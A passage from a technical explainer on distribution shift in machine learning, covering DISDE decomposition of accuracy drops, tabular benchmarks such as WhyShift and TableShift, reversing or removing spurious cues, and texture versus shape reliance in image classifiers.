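P(*Y* | *X*) changes if the second factor does, even if the first is the same everywhere. Suppose a table records who is a manager but not who speaks fluent English. In both place A and place B, 60% of fluent managers and 20% of other managers have high incomes. If 90% of managers are fluent in A and 30% are in B, then 56% of managers have high incomes in A and 32% do in B.

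A model that predicts a high income for managers is correct for 56% of them in the first place and 32% in the second. A cruder model that predicts a low income for them is correct for 44% and 68%. If managers make up a fifth of the records and the models are equally accurate on everyone else, the first model is 2.4 points more accurate overall in the first place and 7.2 points less accurate in the second. Recording fluency would remove the problem. A model that predicts high incomes only for fluent managers is correct for 62% of managers in the first place and 74% in the second.

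### Dividing an accuracy drop with DISDE

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method called DISDE that measures how much of a model's accuracy drop comes from changed outcomes and how much from changed inputs. It compares outcomes only for inputs that occur in both places, because there is no way to tell how outcomes changed for a kind of input that one place lacks. With equally many examples from the old and new data, it works as follows:

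1. Train a domain classifier, a model that estimates from the input alone whether an example comes from the old or the new data.
2. Weight each old example by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new example by the estimated probability that it is old. Inputs typical of only one dataset now count for little, and both datasets have the same mix of inputs, called the shared distribution.
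3. Measure the original model's accuracy on both datasets, with and without the weights.
4. Subtract neighboring accuracies to divide the drop into three parts.

If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the old and new frequencies of an input, its frequency in the shared distribution is proportional to *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)/(*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)). If the datasets differ in size, the weights must be corrected.

Suppose 80% of people in the old data are under 30, but only 20% in the new data. From the old data to the new, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on younger people and from 70% to 65% on older people. The weights make each age group count for half of each dataset.

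| | Old mix of ages | Shared mix | New mix of ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outcomes | 86% | 80% | – |
| New outcomes | – | 72.5% | 68% |

Changed outcomes account for 7.5 points of the 18-point drop, or 42%, in the step from 80% to 72.5%. The other two steps, of 6 and 4.5 points, are due to changed inputs.

Step 3 needs labels from both datasets, though far fewer than training a new model would. The two datasets must also overlap, and the method works only with metrics that are averaged over examples, which excludes F1.

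Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a shift whose cause they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, but left out education, which tends to be higher in Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.29 points of the drop to different outcomes for the same inputs, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.13 points to changed inputs. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, they trained a model only on people up to age 25 and applied it to the general population. DISDE correctly attributed nearly all of the 17-point drop to changed inputs.

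The part of the accuracy drop that DISDE attributes to changed outcomes may come from a missing variable or from a change in class proportions, which can also change P(*Y* | *X*), so it is worth reweighting the class accuracies first. DISDE can also measure the effect of changed class proportions if the label is used in place of the input. Outcomes may have changed even if the part attributed to them is near zero, since the model may lose accuracy on some records and gain as much on others.

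The result also depends on how the inputs are represented. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the features that two neural networks learned from the same satellite images. For a network with standard training, changed outcomes accounted for none of the drop in accuracy between earlier and later images, which fits the tight trend that Miller and colleagues found on a similar split of these images. The other network learned features that make the two periods hard to tell apart, and changed outcomes accounted for 5.29 points of its 7-point drop.

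### The trend when outcomes change

In the 2023 conference paper *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues used DISDE to study when the accuracy trend breaks. Their testbed, WhyShift, has five datasets of census and traffic records. They compared 22 methods, including logistic regression, neural networks and combinations of decision trees, and tested 200 configurations of each method for each shift, over 86,000 in total.

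The table gives R² in raw accuracy across all configurations. The accuracy drop and the share of it due to changed outcomes are for the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. The South Dakota figures come from the study's first version, from July 2023.

| Prediction task | Shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to changed outcomes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
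| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Income over $50,000 | California to South Dakota | – | 65% | 0.501 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
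| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The trend is much tighter in the last two rows, where changed inputs cause most of the drop. But among the other six shifts, R² isn't lower when changed outcomes cause a larger share of the drop. The taxi data have the largest share and the highest R² of the six, and the accident data have the smallest share and the lowest R². Liu and colleagues also created the last row's shift artificially, by resampling Californians by age. The evidence therefore supports a rough contrast between shifts dominated by changed inputs and shifts dominated by changed outcomes, but not a threshold.

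A perfect relationship between the share and R² would be surprising, because the share describes how one model lost accuracy, while R² depends on whether different models lost different amounts. If changed outcomes lower every model's accuracy in proportion to its original value, the points can stay on a line even when the share is 100%.

Models that always predict the same class may also contribute to the low R² for Puerto Rico. If low incomes are as common in WhyShift's data as in the similar census data used by Mattioli and colleagues, any such models in WhyShift would be among the least accurate in California and the most accurate in Puerto Rico.

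Liu and colleagues give two different figures for how often changed outcomes are the main reason for a large drop. In the introduction, they attribute 80% of drops larger than 8 points primarily to changed outcomes. In the results section, they report that changed outcomes account for over half of the drop in 87.2% of such cases, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. Both passages mention 169 pairs of places or years, but that is the total number of natural pairs in the testbed, and no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%. The results section's percentages would fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47.

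An August 2025 revision of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and again finds that changed outcomes are the most common kind of shift. The evidence therefore supports the claim that they were the main factor in most of the large drops in these datasets, but not an exact percentage. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause these shifts, and expect them to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

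Liu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a configuration for Puerto Rico. Choosing by average accuracy in California worked about as well as choosing by accuracy on the worst subgroup or the smallest difference between subgroups. Choosing by accuracy on labeled data from Puerto Rico worked substantially better for some methods, including the decision-tree combinations. So when outcomes have changed, accuracy on even a small labeled sample from the new place may be a better way to choose a model than in-distribution accuracy.

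### Adding English proficiency to the Puerto Rico data

To find out why outcomes differed, Liu and colleagues trained one model on each place's data, weighted to the shared distribution, and looked for the records on which the two models' predictions differed most. Many of these records belonged to college-educated people in management, business, finance, law or education. Such jobs usually require good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the missing variable was English proficiency. The census included a question about it, but the income dataset left it out.

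When they added it, XGBoost's accuracy drop between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Accuracy in Puerto Rico improved for all 22 methods, although none had trained on data from there. The original table therefore lacked information that helps explain why similar records had different outcomes in the two places.

However, the result doesn't show that poor English caused the lower incomes. The share of people with limited English is far higher in Puerto Rico than in California, so the new column also partly identifies where a person lives. A model could use it to predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico even if the real cause were the local economy. Liu and colleagues say only that the missing column may be one cause. A stricter test would compare people in the two places who have the same record and English proficiency. If their outcomes still differed, other variables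 would be missing too.

Adding the same English proficiency column brought no significant improvement in South Dakota. This fits both explanations, because English proficiency can't account for much of the difference between two mainly English-speaking states and doesn't help a model tell them apart. A missing variable that explains one shift may therefore be useless for another, even with the same training data.

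The repaired model may still be a poor choice for Puerto Rico, where its accuracy was about 80%. Always predicting a low income would be right about 89% of the time there if incomes in the WhyShift data are distributed as in Mattioli and colleagues' data. Liu and colleagues also don't give an R² in their plot of the repaired models, so the smaller drop doesn't show that in-distribution accuracy now predicts accuracy in Puerto Rico.

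If no suitable variable is available, collecting labels for the affected records may help. Liu and colleagues added 250 labeled records from Puerto Rico to the training data of five methods. Records from the group with the largest disagreement improved accuracy more than records chosen at random.

### Why TableShift found a linear trend

Another study of tabular data seems to contradict WhyShift. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. They tested each model on a group absent from its training data, such as people from another region or patients with another type of insurance. They report a linear trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81.

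Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each shift, while Gardner and colleagues computed one correlation across all 15 tasks. That correlation largely reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. For example, most methods scored about 97% in-distribution and 96% after the shift when predicting unemployment, but about 65% and 60% when predicting hospital readmission. These differences produce a rising trend even if, within each task, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy are no more accurate after the shift.

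Gardner and colleagues also published every method's accuracy on each task, so R² can be calculated within a task. It is 0.96 for predicting who receives food stamps in another region and 0.84 for predicting low graduation rates at other types of college. For predicting income in another region, it is 0.95 across all 19 methods but only about 0.35 without the two weakest. Tabular data can show a tight trend within one task, though the trend sometimes depends on a few weak models.

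Some of the tasks can't show a trend. For lead exposure in children, all 12 methods scored 97.1% in-distribution and 92.0% after the shift. Those figures exactly match the shares of children without raised lead levels in the two test sets, so the models probably predicted "no" for almost everyone. Eight of the 12 methods for predicting missed payments on home-equity loans had the same problem, scoring 74.5% in-distribution and 43.1% after the shift. When a model always predicts the same class, its accuracy drops only because the class proportions changed.

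Gardner and colleagues identify changed class proportions as an important factor. Larger changes tended to come with larger accuracy drops (a correlation of 0.71), and the four tasks farthest from the trend were the ones they list with the largest changes. They also report that in-distribution accuracy and the change in proportions together explain 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy, but this figure is probably too high. For CatBoost, the method with the best average shifted accuracy, fitting the published results with an ordinary regression that includes an intercept gives an R² of about 0.74. Leaving out the intercept raises it to 0.99, because R² then measures variation from zero instead of from the average accuracy.

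The choice of models may explain part of the difference between the studies. Gardner and colleagues plotted only the best configuration of each method, as judged by in-distribution accuracy, while Liu and colleagues plotted all 200, including poor ones. The shifts also differed in size. A well-tuned model lost only 1.25 points on TableShift's income task, compared with 10.3 between California and Puerto Rico.

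It is harder to tell whether TableShift also contains less concept shift. Gardner and colleagues estimated concept shift by comparing a neural network's internal features on the old and new inputs. This measure uses no labels from the new data, so it can't separate a change in outcomes from a change in inputs. Across the tasks, it had a correlation of 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift. They describe both measures as approximations. TableShift has labels for the old and new data in every task, so applying DISDE would show whether outcomes changed least in the tasks with a tight trend.

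## Checking whether a learned cue has reversed

A spurious cue can reverse even when annotators follow the same rules and identical inputs still have the same outcomes. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study of a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. This would mislead a hospital that used such a model to find untreated patients, because they don't have a tube yet and a patient who has one may already have recovered.

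When a cue reverses, any model that relies on it becomes less accurate. This can weaken the relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy if the models with higher in-distribution accuracy lose more accuracy than the others. To check for this, one can compare the models on examples where the cue and the label disagree.

### When reversal flattens, inverts or bends the trend

An example is agreeing if the spurious cue points to its correct label, and conflicting if the cue points to a different one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) divides CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, this way. The task is to recognize blond hair, and models typically learn to use gender as a cue because the set contains very few blond men. A blond man is a conflicting example because the cue points to "not blond".

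If a shift changes only the share of conflicting examples, from *c*₁ to *c*₂, the slope formula for changed class proportions applies again. With *b* as the number of extra points on conflicting examples for each extra point on agreeing ones, the slope in raw accuracy is

(1 − *c*₂ + *c*₂ × *b*) / (1 − *c*₁ + *c*₁ × *b*).

The table gives this slope for training-like data with 10% conflicting examples. At 50% the cue carries no information (if the classes are balanced), and at 90% it has fully reversed.

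| Change on conflicting examples per point gained on agreeing ones (*b*) | Slope at 50% conflicting | Slope at 90% conflicting | Share of conflicting examples at which the trend is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | None |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 100% |
| −0.25 | 0.43 | −0.14 | 80% |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |

Even when a cue fully reverses, shifted accuracy still rises with in-distribution accuracy if the models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on examples where the cue conflicts with the label. The trend inverts only if those models do worse on the conflicting examples, and by enough to outweigh their gains on examples where the cue and label agree.

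The trend bends if *b* changes as models improve. Suppose three models, from weakest to strongest, have accuracies of 70%, 90% and 95% on agreeing examples and 50%, 40% and 70% on conflicting ones. Their in-distribution accuracies are 68%, 85% and 92.5%. When 50% of examples conflict, they score 60%, 65% and 82.5%, so the trend rises slowly and then steeply. When 90% conflict, they score 52%, 45% and 72.5%, so the trend falls and then rises.

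Liang and colleagues found curves of this kind in experiments with 500 models on each of six datasets. Their training data contained, for example, 90% majority and 10% minority examples, and their shifted test sets contained equal numbers of both. In three datasets, a spurious cue defined the groups. One of these had mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs were the minority. The other three datasets also had a minority group, but no obvious spurious cue. The trend was curved in all six, but more strongly in the three with a spurious cue.

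That comparison could reflect other differences between the datasets, so Liang and colleagues also varied the strength of the spurious correlation in the training data. A stronger correlation made the relation between majority and minority accuracy more curved. In some ranges, minority accuracy consistently fell as majority accuracy rose. Their shifted sets were balanced, so the cue no longer predicted the label, but it had not reversed. If the shifted sets held mostly minority examples, the same models would show a sharper bend, and in those ranges shifted accuracy could fall as majority accuracy rose.

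### Wrong labels and nuisance features

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show how wrong labels in the training data can make a model rely on nuisance features, and when that reliance lowers shifted accuracy.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier, which predicts the positive class if its score, the weighted sum of the features, is above zero. Some features, the signal, fully determine the true label, and the rest are nuisance features. The shift adds independent random amounts to the nuisance features only. Let *m* be the number of nuisance features with a nonzero weight, and *C* the highest score that the classifier gives any input. The theorem has three conditions:

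- The nonzero weights on nuisance features all have sizes between τ and *M*.
- On average, giving larger weights more influence, the shift moves these features against the sign of their weights by at least γ.
- *C* is at most *m*τγ, a lower limit on how far the shift reduces the score on average.

An input in the predicted positive class then changes class with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

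Γ = *m*(τγ − *C*/*m*)² / (2σ²*M*²)

and σ limits the random variation of the shift in each feature. For example, suppose 100 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.1, the shift moves each of them by an average of 0.25 against its weight, and σ is 0.25. The score falls by 2.5 on average. If no score exceeds 2, each positive prediction changes with a probability of at least 86%. With 200 such features, the change is practically certain.

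If the training data has label noise, a model that fits every label must put weight on the nuisance features to memorize the wrong labels, because the signal features contradict them. With a larger training set, the model learns more about the signal but also has more wrong labels to memorize. In-distribution accuracy can therefore rise while shifted accuracy falls. Sanyal and colleagues prove the link between label noise and nuisance weights only for the linear model with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data exactly.

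A simulation tested the theory with logistic regression models trained on datasets of different sizes. The data had one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and 20% of the training labels were flipped by default. Without flipped labels, in-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together. As the share of flipped labels increased, the correlation between the two accuracies became almost perfectly negative.

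But the simulated shift was close to a worst case. Sanyal and colleagues built a separate shift for each trained model, moving the nuisance features by 0.25 against the signs of that model's weights. When they rotated the shift away from this direction, the correlation stayed negative up to about 45 degrees and then became more positive. The negative trend therefore requires a shift related to what the models learned, and the theorem by Miller and colleagues assumes there is no such relation.

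Sanyal and colleagues also trained about 400 neural networks on satellite images with five land-use labels. They selected the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of world region and label, and they corrupted each label with probability 0.5. The shifted test set was the standard set of later images, without the artificial pairing.

| Training condition | Relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy |
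|---|---|
| Noisy labels, all fitted | Negative |
| Correct labels, all fitted | Positive |
| Noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |
| Noisy labels, no pairing of region and label | Almost no correlation |

In this experiment, the trend was negative only when the data contained both the spurious cue and wrong labels, and the models had memorized those labels. Stopping training early, using smaller networks or penalizing large weights more strongly kept the trend positive. But the share of wrong labels was far higher than the 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for widely used test sets, so ordinary labeling mistakes may have a much smaller effect.

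A negative trend doesn't always require label noise. Teney and colleagues found a clear one on Waterbirds, and the formula for agreeing and conflicting examples gives a negative slope even when every label is correct.

### Whether a rising line rules out harmful cues

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that most benchmarks don't test for harmful reversals, so the rising trend on most benchmarks doesn't show that such reversals are rare in practice. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data.

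They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. Roughly, the shift must change the association between a spurious cue and the label in a way that makes relying on the cue harmful. In the earlier example with two cues, a classifier that weights both equally performs worse than one that ignores the spurious cue only after that cue has lost about 59% of its strength.

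Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose color is a spurious cue. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested several training methods on versions of this dataset. The models were accurate when color's link to the label had a strength of 90% or 80%, but did poorly when the link was reversed at 90% strength. A benchmark that only weakened the link from 90% to 80%, without reversing it, would not have exposed their reliance on color.

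Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that the accuracy trend disappears when their conditions hold. They therefore take the rising trends in their audit of datasets from the benchmark collections DomainBed and WILDS as evidence that most of these datasets are misspecified. For future benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change these correlations.

If their theorem applies, a rising trend on a benchmark can't establish that a model is free of harmful cues. But the theorem doesn't show that the reversals missing from benchmarks are common in deployment. Benchmark designers usually choose shifted data by labels such as hospital, camera or image style, rather than by sampling deployments at random. *OoD-Bench* (2022) reports that researchers long concentrated on datasets dominated by "diversity shift", in which the new data contain unfamiliar features,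 and only later turned to spurious correlations. The number of benchmarks with a rising trend therefore depends on what researchers chose to test as well as how often cues reverse.

The measured trends are still useful for predicting similar shifts. A tight trend between accuracy on earlier and later satellite images is good evidence about accuracy on the next few years of images, but poor evidence about how well a collapsed-lung detector will work when its patients no longer have chest tubes.

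The theorem's conclusion also depends on which models are plotted. In the earlier two-cue example, shifted accuracy still rises with in-distribution accuracy after a full reversal if all the classifiers rely on the spurious cue to the same degree and rely more on the stable cue. A rising trend therefore doesn't rule out a harmful mistake that all the models share. Stanford HAI reports a recommendation to prefer benchmarks without a rising trend, but the trend can also be missing because the labels changed or the test set has too few independent examples. Checking for a reversal therefore requires testing the cue directly.

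### A reversal hidden within a rising trend

A correlation can also hold across a whole shifted test set and still mislead models on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the association between occupation and gender, for example, may hold in both training and test data yet still cause errors on people who don't fit it. They are responding to the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate.

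Their method, OODSelect, finds subsets of the shifted data where models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse, and it doesn't require a named cue. It records which models classify each shifted example correctly, then looks for a subset of a chosen size that minimizes the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth collection. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 shifted images and −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000.

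A search for low correlations could find one by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with other models. The result held when the two groups had different types of architecture, though this weakened the correlation. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. A change in class proportions doesn't explain it either, since 39% of the selected images and 38% of all images showed no abnormality.

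The held-out models make it unlikely that the negative trend is an accident of particular models. But both groups learned from the same training data and classified the same shifted images, so the check doesn't show that a new sample of images would contain a similar subset. It also doesn't identify the cause. If some conditions are labeled differently in the fifth collection, models that learned the original labeling best would do worst on those images, and held-out models would show the same pattern.

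Better models may lose only a little accuracy on the subset, despite the negative correlation. The subset contains 77% of the images, so for the overall trend to rise, accuracy on the other 23% must rise more than 3.3 times as steeply as it falls on the subset.

The size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied widely across datasets. It contained about half of the shifted comments in Civil Comments but 6% of the images in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Vision-language models that had not been trained specifically for these tasks still had positive correlations on the selected subsets, including 0.94 for the X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show robustness, because the models' training data may have resembled neither the original nor the shifted images, or may have included both.

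### Plotting the trend where cue and label disagree

A developer who suspects a particular cue can test it more directly:

1. List features that could predict the label in training but not in use.
2. For each feature, find or create examples in which it points to the wrong label, along with comparable examples in which it points to the right one.
3. Measure every model's accuracy on both groups, giving each class the same weight in both.
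4. Plot accuracy on the conflicting examples against in-distribution accuracy, using only these examples for the vertical axis.
5. Plot accuracy on the conflicting examples against accuracy on the agreeing ones to estimate *b*.

The best way to find candidate cues is often to learn how people collected the data, including when doctors take X-rays. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists common ones: textures, backgrounds, rare words, clinical rules of thumb and demographic attributes such as gender or race.

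If data are available from several environments, such as different places or periods, one can also look for features whose influence on a model varies between them. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio to measure this. In the setting it assumes, a model's sensitivity to a causal feature stays constant across environments, while its sensitivity to a spurious feature changes with the shift. The environments must differ enough, mainly in their spurious features. The analysis also assumes that all spurious features shift by the same amount, so the ratio is better used to find features that may be spurious than to prove that they are.

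Existing data may already contain enough conflicting examples. If 10% of 5,000 held-out images are conflicting, a model's accuracy can be measured on 500 of them, with a standard error of 2.2 points if its accuracy is 60%. It is better to measure in-distribution accuracy on separate images, because shared sampling errors would make the trend look more positive than it is.

Examples found in existing data may also differ in ways unrelated to the cue. For example, collapsed lungs without a chest tube may be milder cases that are harder to recognize. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that detect fake speech. A change in conditions lowers the accuracy of almost any model, so a drop alone doesn't show that the model learned the wrong features. Showing that requires changing the suspected cue while preserving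 the real evidence for the label.

A test on photographs of cows could replace the grass with sand and leave the cow unchanged. The editing itself may lower accuracy, so the comparison group should contain cows pasted onto different grass. If accuracy falls on sand but not on new grass, the background is probably the cause.

If accuracy on the conflicting examples rises with in-distribution accuracy, a reversal of this cue alone is unlikely to invert the overall trend, though it may still lower every model's accuracy. If accuracy on the conflicting examples falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, the estimate of *b* is negative. The overall trend then becomes flat when conflicting examples make up 1/(1 − *b*) of the shifted data, and it reverses beyond that share. With *b* = −0.25, models that are more accurate in-distribution remain more accurate on the shifted data until 80% of the shifted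 examples are conflicting. A developer who expects a share near or above that limit should instead compare models by accuracy on the expected mix of agreeing and conflicting examples.

This test covers only the cues on the list, and people may not be able to perceive some cues that models use. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite the finding that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that humans have not been able to identify. OODSelect can find subsets affected by such cues, but it needs labeled shifted data and many models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a stable correlation required 610 models for Camelyon17 and 1,010 for VLCS, a dataset of everyday photographs. When they asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, the descriptions weren't consistent enough to identify the cues.

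## Checking whether a learned cue has disappeared

A photograph of a cow shows the animal's outline, the color and texture of its hide, and usually some grass. A pencil sketch may keep only the outline, so models that relied on the hide or the grass are at a disadvantage. Removing a cue is usually a milder shift than reversing it, but it can still change which model is best.

### What takes the cue's place

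When the background is removed from an image, something else has to fill the space. Plain gray is constant across classes. A background from a randomly chosen photograph is noise, because it varies but carries no information about the label. A background typical of another class is misleading, which makes the shift a cue reversal. People may call all three "removing the background", but they have different effects on the trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy.

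| What replaces the cue | Trend if all models rely on the cue equally | Trend if models differ mainly in how much they rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral constant | Rises | Flat, with little scatter, because models lose only what the cue had added |
| Noise | Rises with a lower slope | Scattered, or falling if better models owe their lead to the cue |
| A misleading value | Rises with a much lower slope, or falls if the cue outweighs the stable cues | Widely scattered or steeply falling |

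A constant is neutral only if it favors no class. A white background might resemble snow and favor polar bears. Suppose the spurious cue in the earlier two-cue example is fixed at its class 1 average. The classifier that weights both cues equally then gets 97.7% of class 1 right but only 50% of class 2, an average of 73.9%. That is slightly worse than the 76.0% it scores when the cue is pure noise, and far below the 84.1% with a neutral constant.

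For this kind of test, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on several backgrounds: uniform black, uniform white, and random noise whose strength falls with spatial frequency. If a model's accuracy differs between the black and white backgrounds, at least one of them isn't neutral for that model.

### Early evidence on backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested the three replacements separately. They grouped ImageNet images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects and placed them on a black background, on backgrounds from random classes, or on backgrounds that always came from one particular wrong class. As a control, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class. The table gives the accuracy of five networks trained on ImageNet.

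| ImageNet accuracy | Nine classes, unmodified images | Background from the same class | Background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% |
| 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| 78.5% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% |
| 80.0% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% |

The third network, a ResNet-50, loses 19.9 points of accuracy when random backgrounds replace the original ones. It loses 13.9 points even in the control, where the new background comes from the right class, probably because of rough edges and other side effects of the editing. Only the other 6.0 points come from removing the background's information about the label.

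The second and third networks differ by 0.4 points on ImageNet but by 8.5 on random backgrounds, as we would expect if they rely on backgrounds to different degrees. However, all five networks rank in the same order on the unmodified nine-class images as on random backgrounds. Some of the differences in accuracy on the unmodified images are no larger than the sampling error of about 0.3 points, so the perfect match may be partly luck.

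Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on every variant generally rose with ImageNet accuracy, even when the backgrounds were misleading. The better networks were also better at classifying backgrounds with the object removed, but they had improved even more at recognizing objects, so the trend didn't reverse.

A small drop doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy after the shift. Xiao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the nine classes alone. Its accuracy fell 14.3 points between same-class and random backgrounds, while that of the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet fell 6.0. The two were almost equally accurate on random backgrounds, at 75.6% and 76.3% respectively. The nine-class model had the larger drop because matching backgrounds had helped it more.

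ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, tests a similar change without cutting and pasting. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found an R² of 0.95 between accuracy on ObjectNet and accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes. In-distribution accuracy therefore predicted accuracy in unusual scenes well for the ImageNet models of that time.

### Whether networks depend on texture

Texture is harder to remove cleanly than a background. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared 97 people with four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings of edges. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that this could be because such images look unlike anything in the training data.

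Geirhos et al. (2019) made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. Later authors call this percentage the shape bias.

That experiment tests reversal, because the texture points to a wrong class. For a test closer to removal, Geirhos and colleagues gave ImageNet photographs the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on the original photographs and 16.4% on the stylized ones. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images scored 79.0% on stylized images and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The stylized images therefore still contained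 enough information to identify most objects, but the ordinary network hadn't learned to use it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this account. They argue that testing a model on images whose cues conflict shows which cue its predictions follow, which may not be the cue its accuracy depends on. The images also had texture all over the background, and that texture included color and parts of shapes. The human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

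Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, removed color by converting images to grayscale, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mostly disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 images. The table shows each group's or network's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original images.

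| | Texture suppressed | Color removed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 93% | 97% | 95% | 65% |
| CLIP | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

If Burgert and colleagues are right, removing fine texture alone should reduce most networks' accuracy relatively little, so a large drop on sketches needs another explanation. A network's shape bias would also be a poor measure of how much accuracy it loses when a cue is removed. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) similarly warns that a bias measured with conflicting cues may not carry over to images with only one of them.

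But Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Part of the difference between the drops may therefore come from shuffling being the stronger treatment. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The results are strong evidence that local shape matters, but weaker evidence that texture doesn't.

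Removing a cue can also weaken the relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the altered ones. The two ResNet-50 networks have accuracies of 95.4% and 93.1% on the original images, but about 26% and 58% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Across all 12 networks, accuracy on the original images accounts for about 48% of the variation in accuracy with texture suppressed and 40% with local shape disrupted. Without the basic ResNet-50, these figures rise to 72% and 75%. Burgert and colleagues chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, so the basic ResNet-50's accuracy on the original images was probably too high.

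In a larger comparison, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 models trained with different methods. ImageNet accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on most other test sets, but no significant correlation with accuracy on stylized images. Models with a stronger shape bias also tended to have lower ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that using texture helps on ordinary photographs, so replacing texture with noise can cancel the advantage of models with higher ImageNet accuracy.

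### Sketches and renditions

Sketches remove color and most texture together, and often leave the background blank. ImageNet-Sketch contains hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

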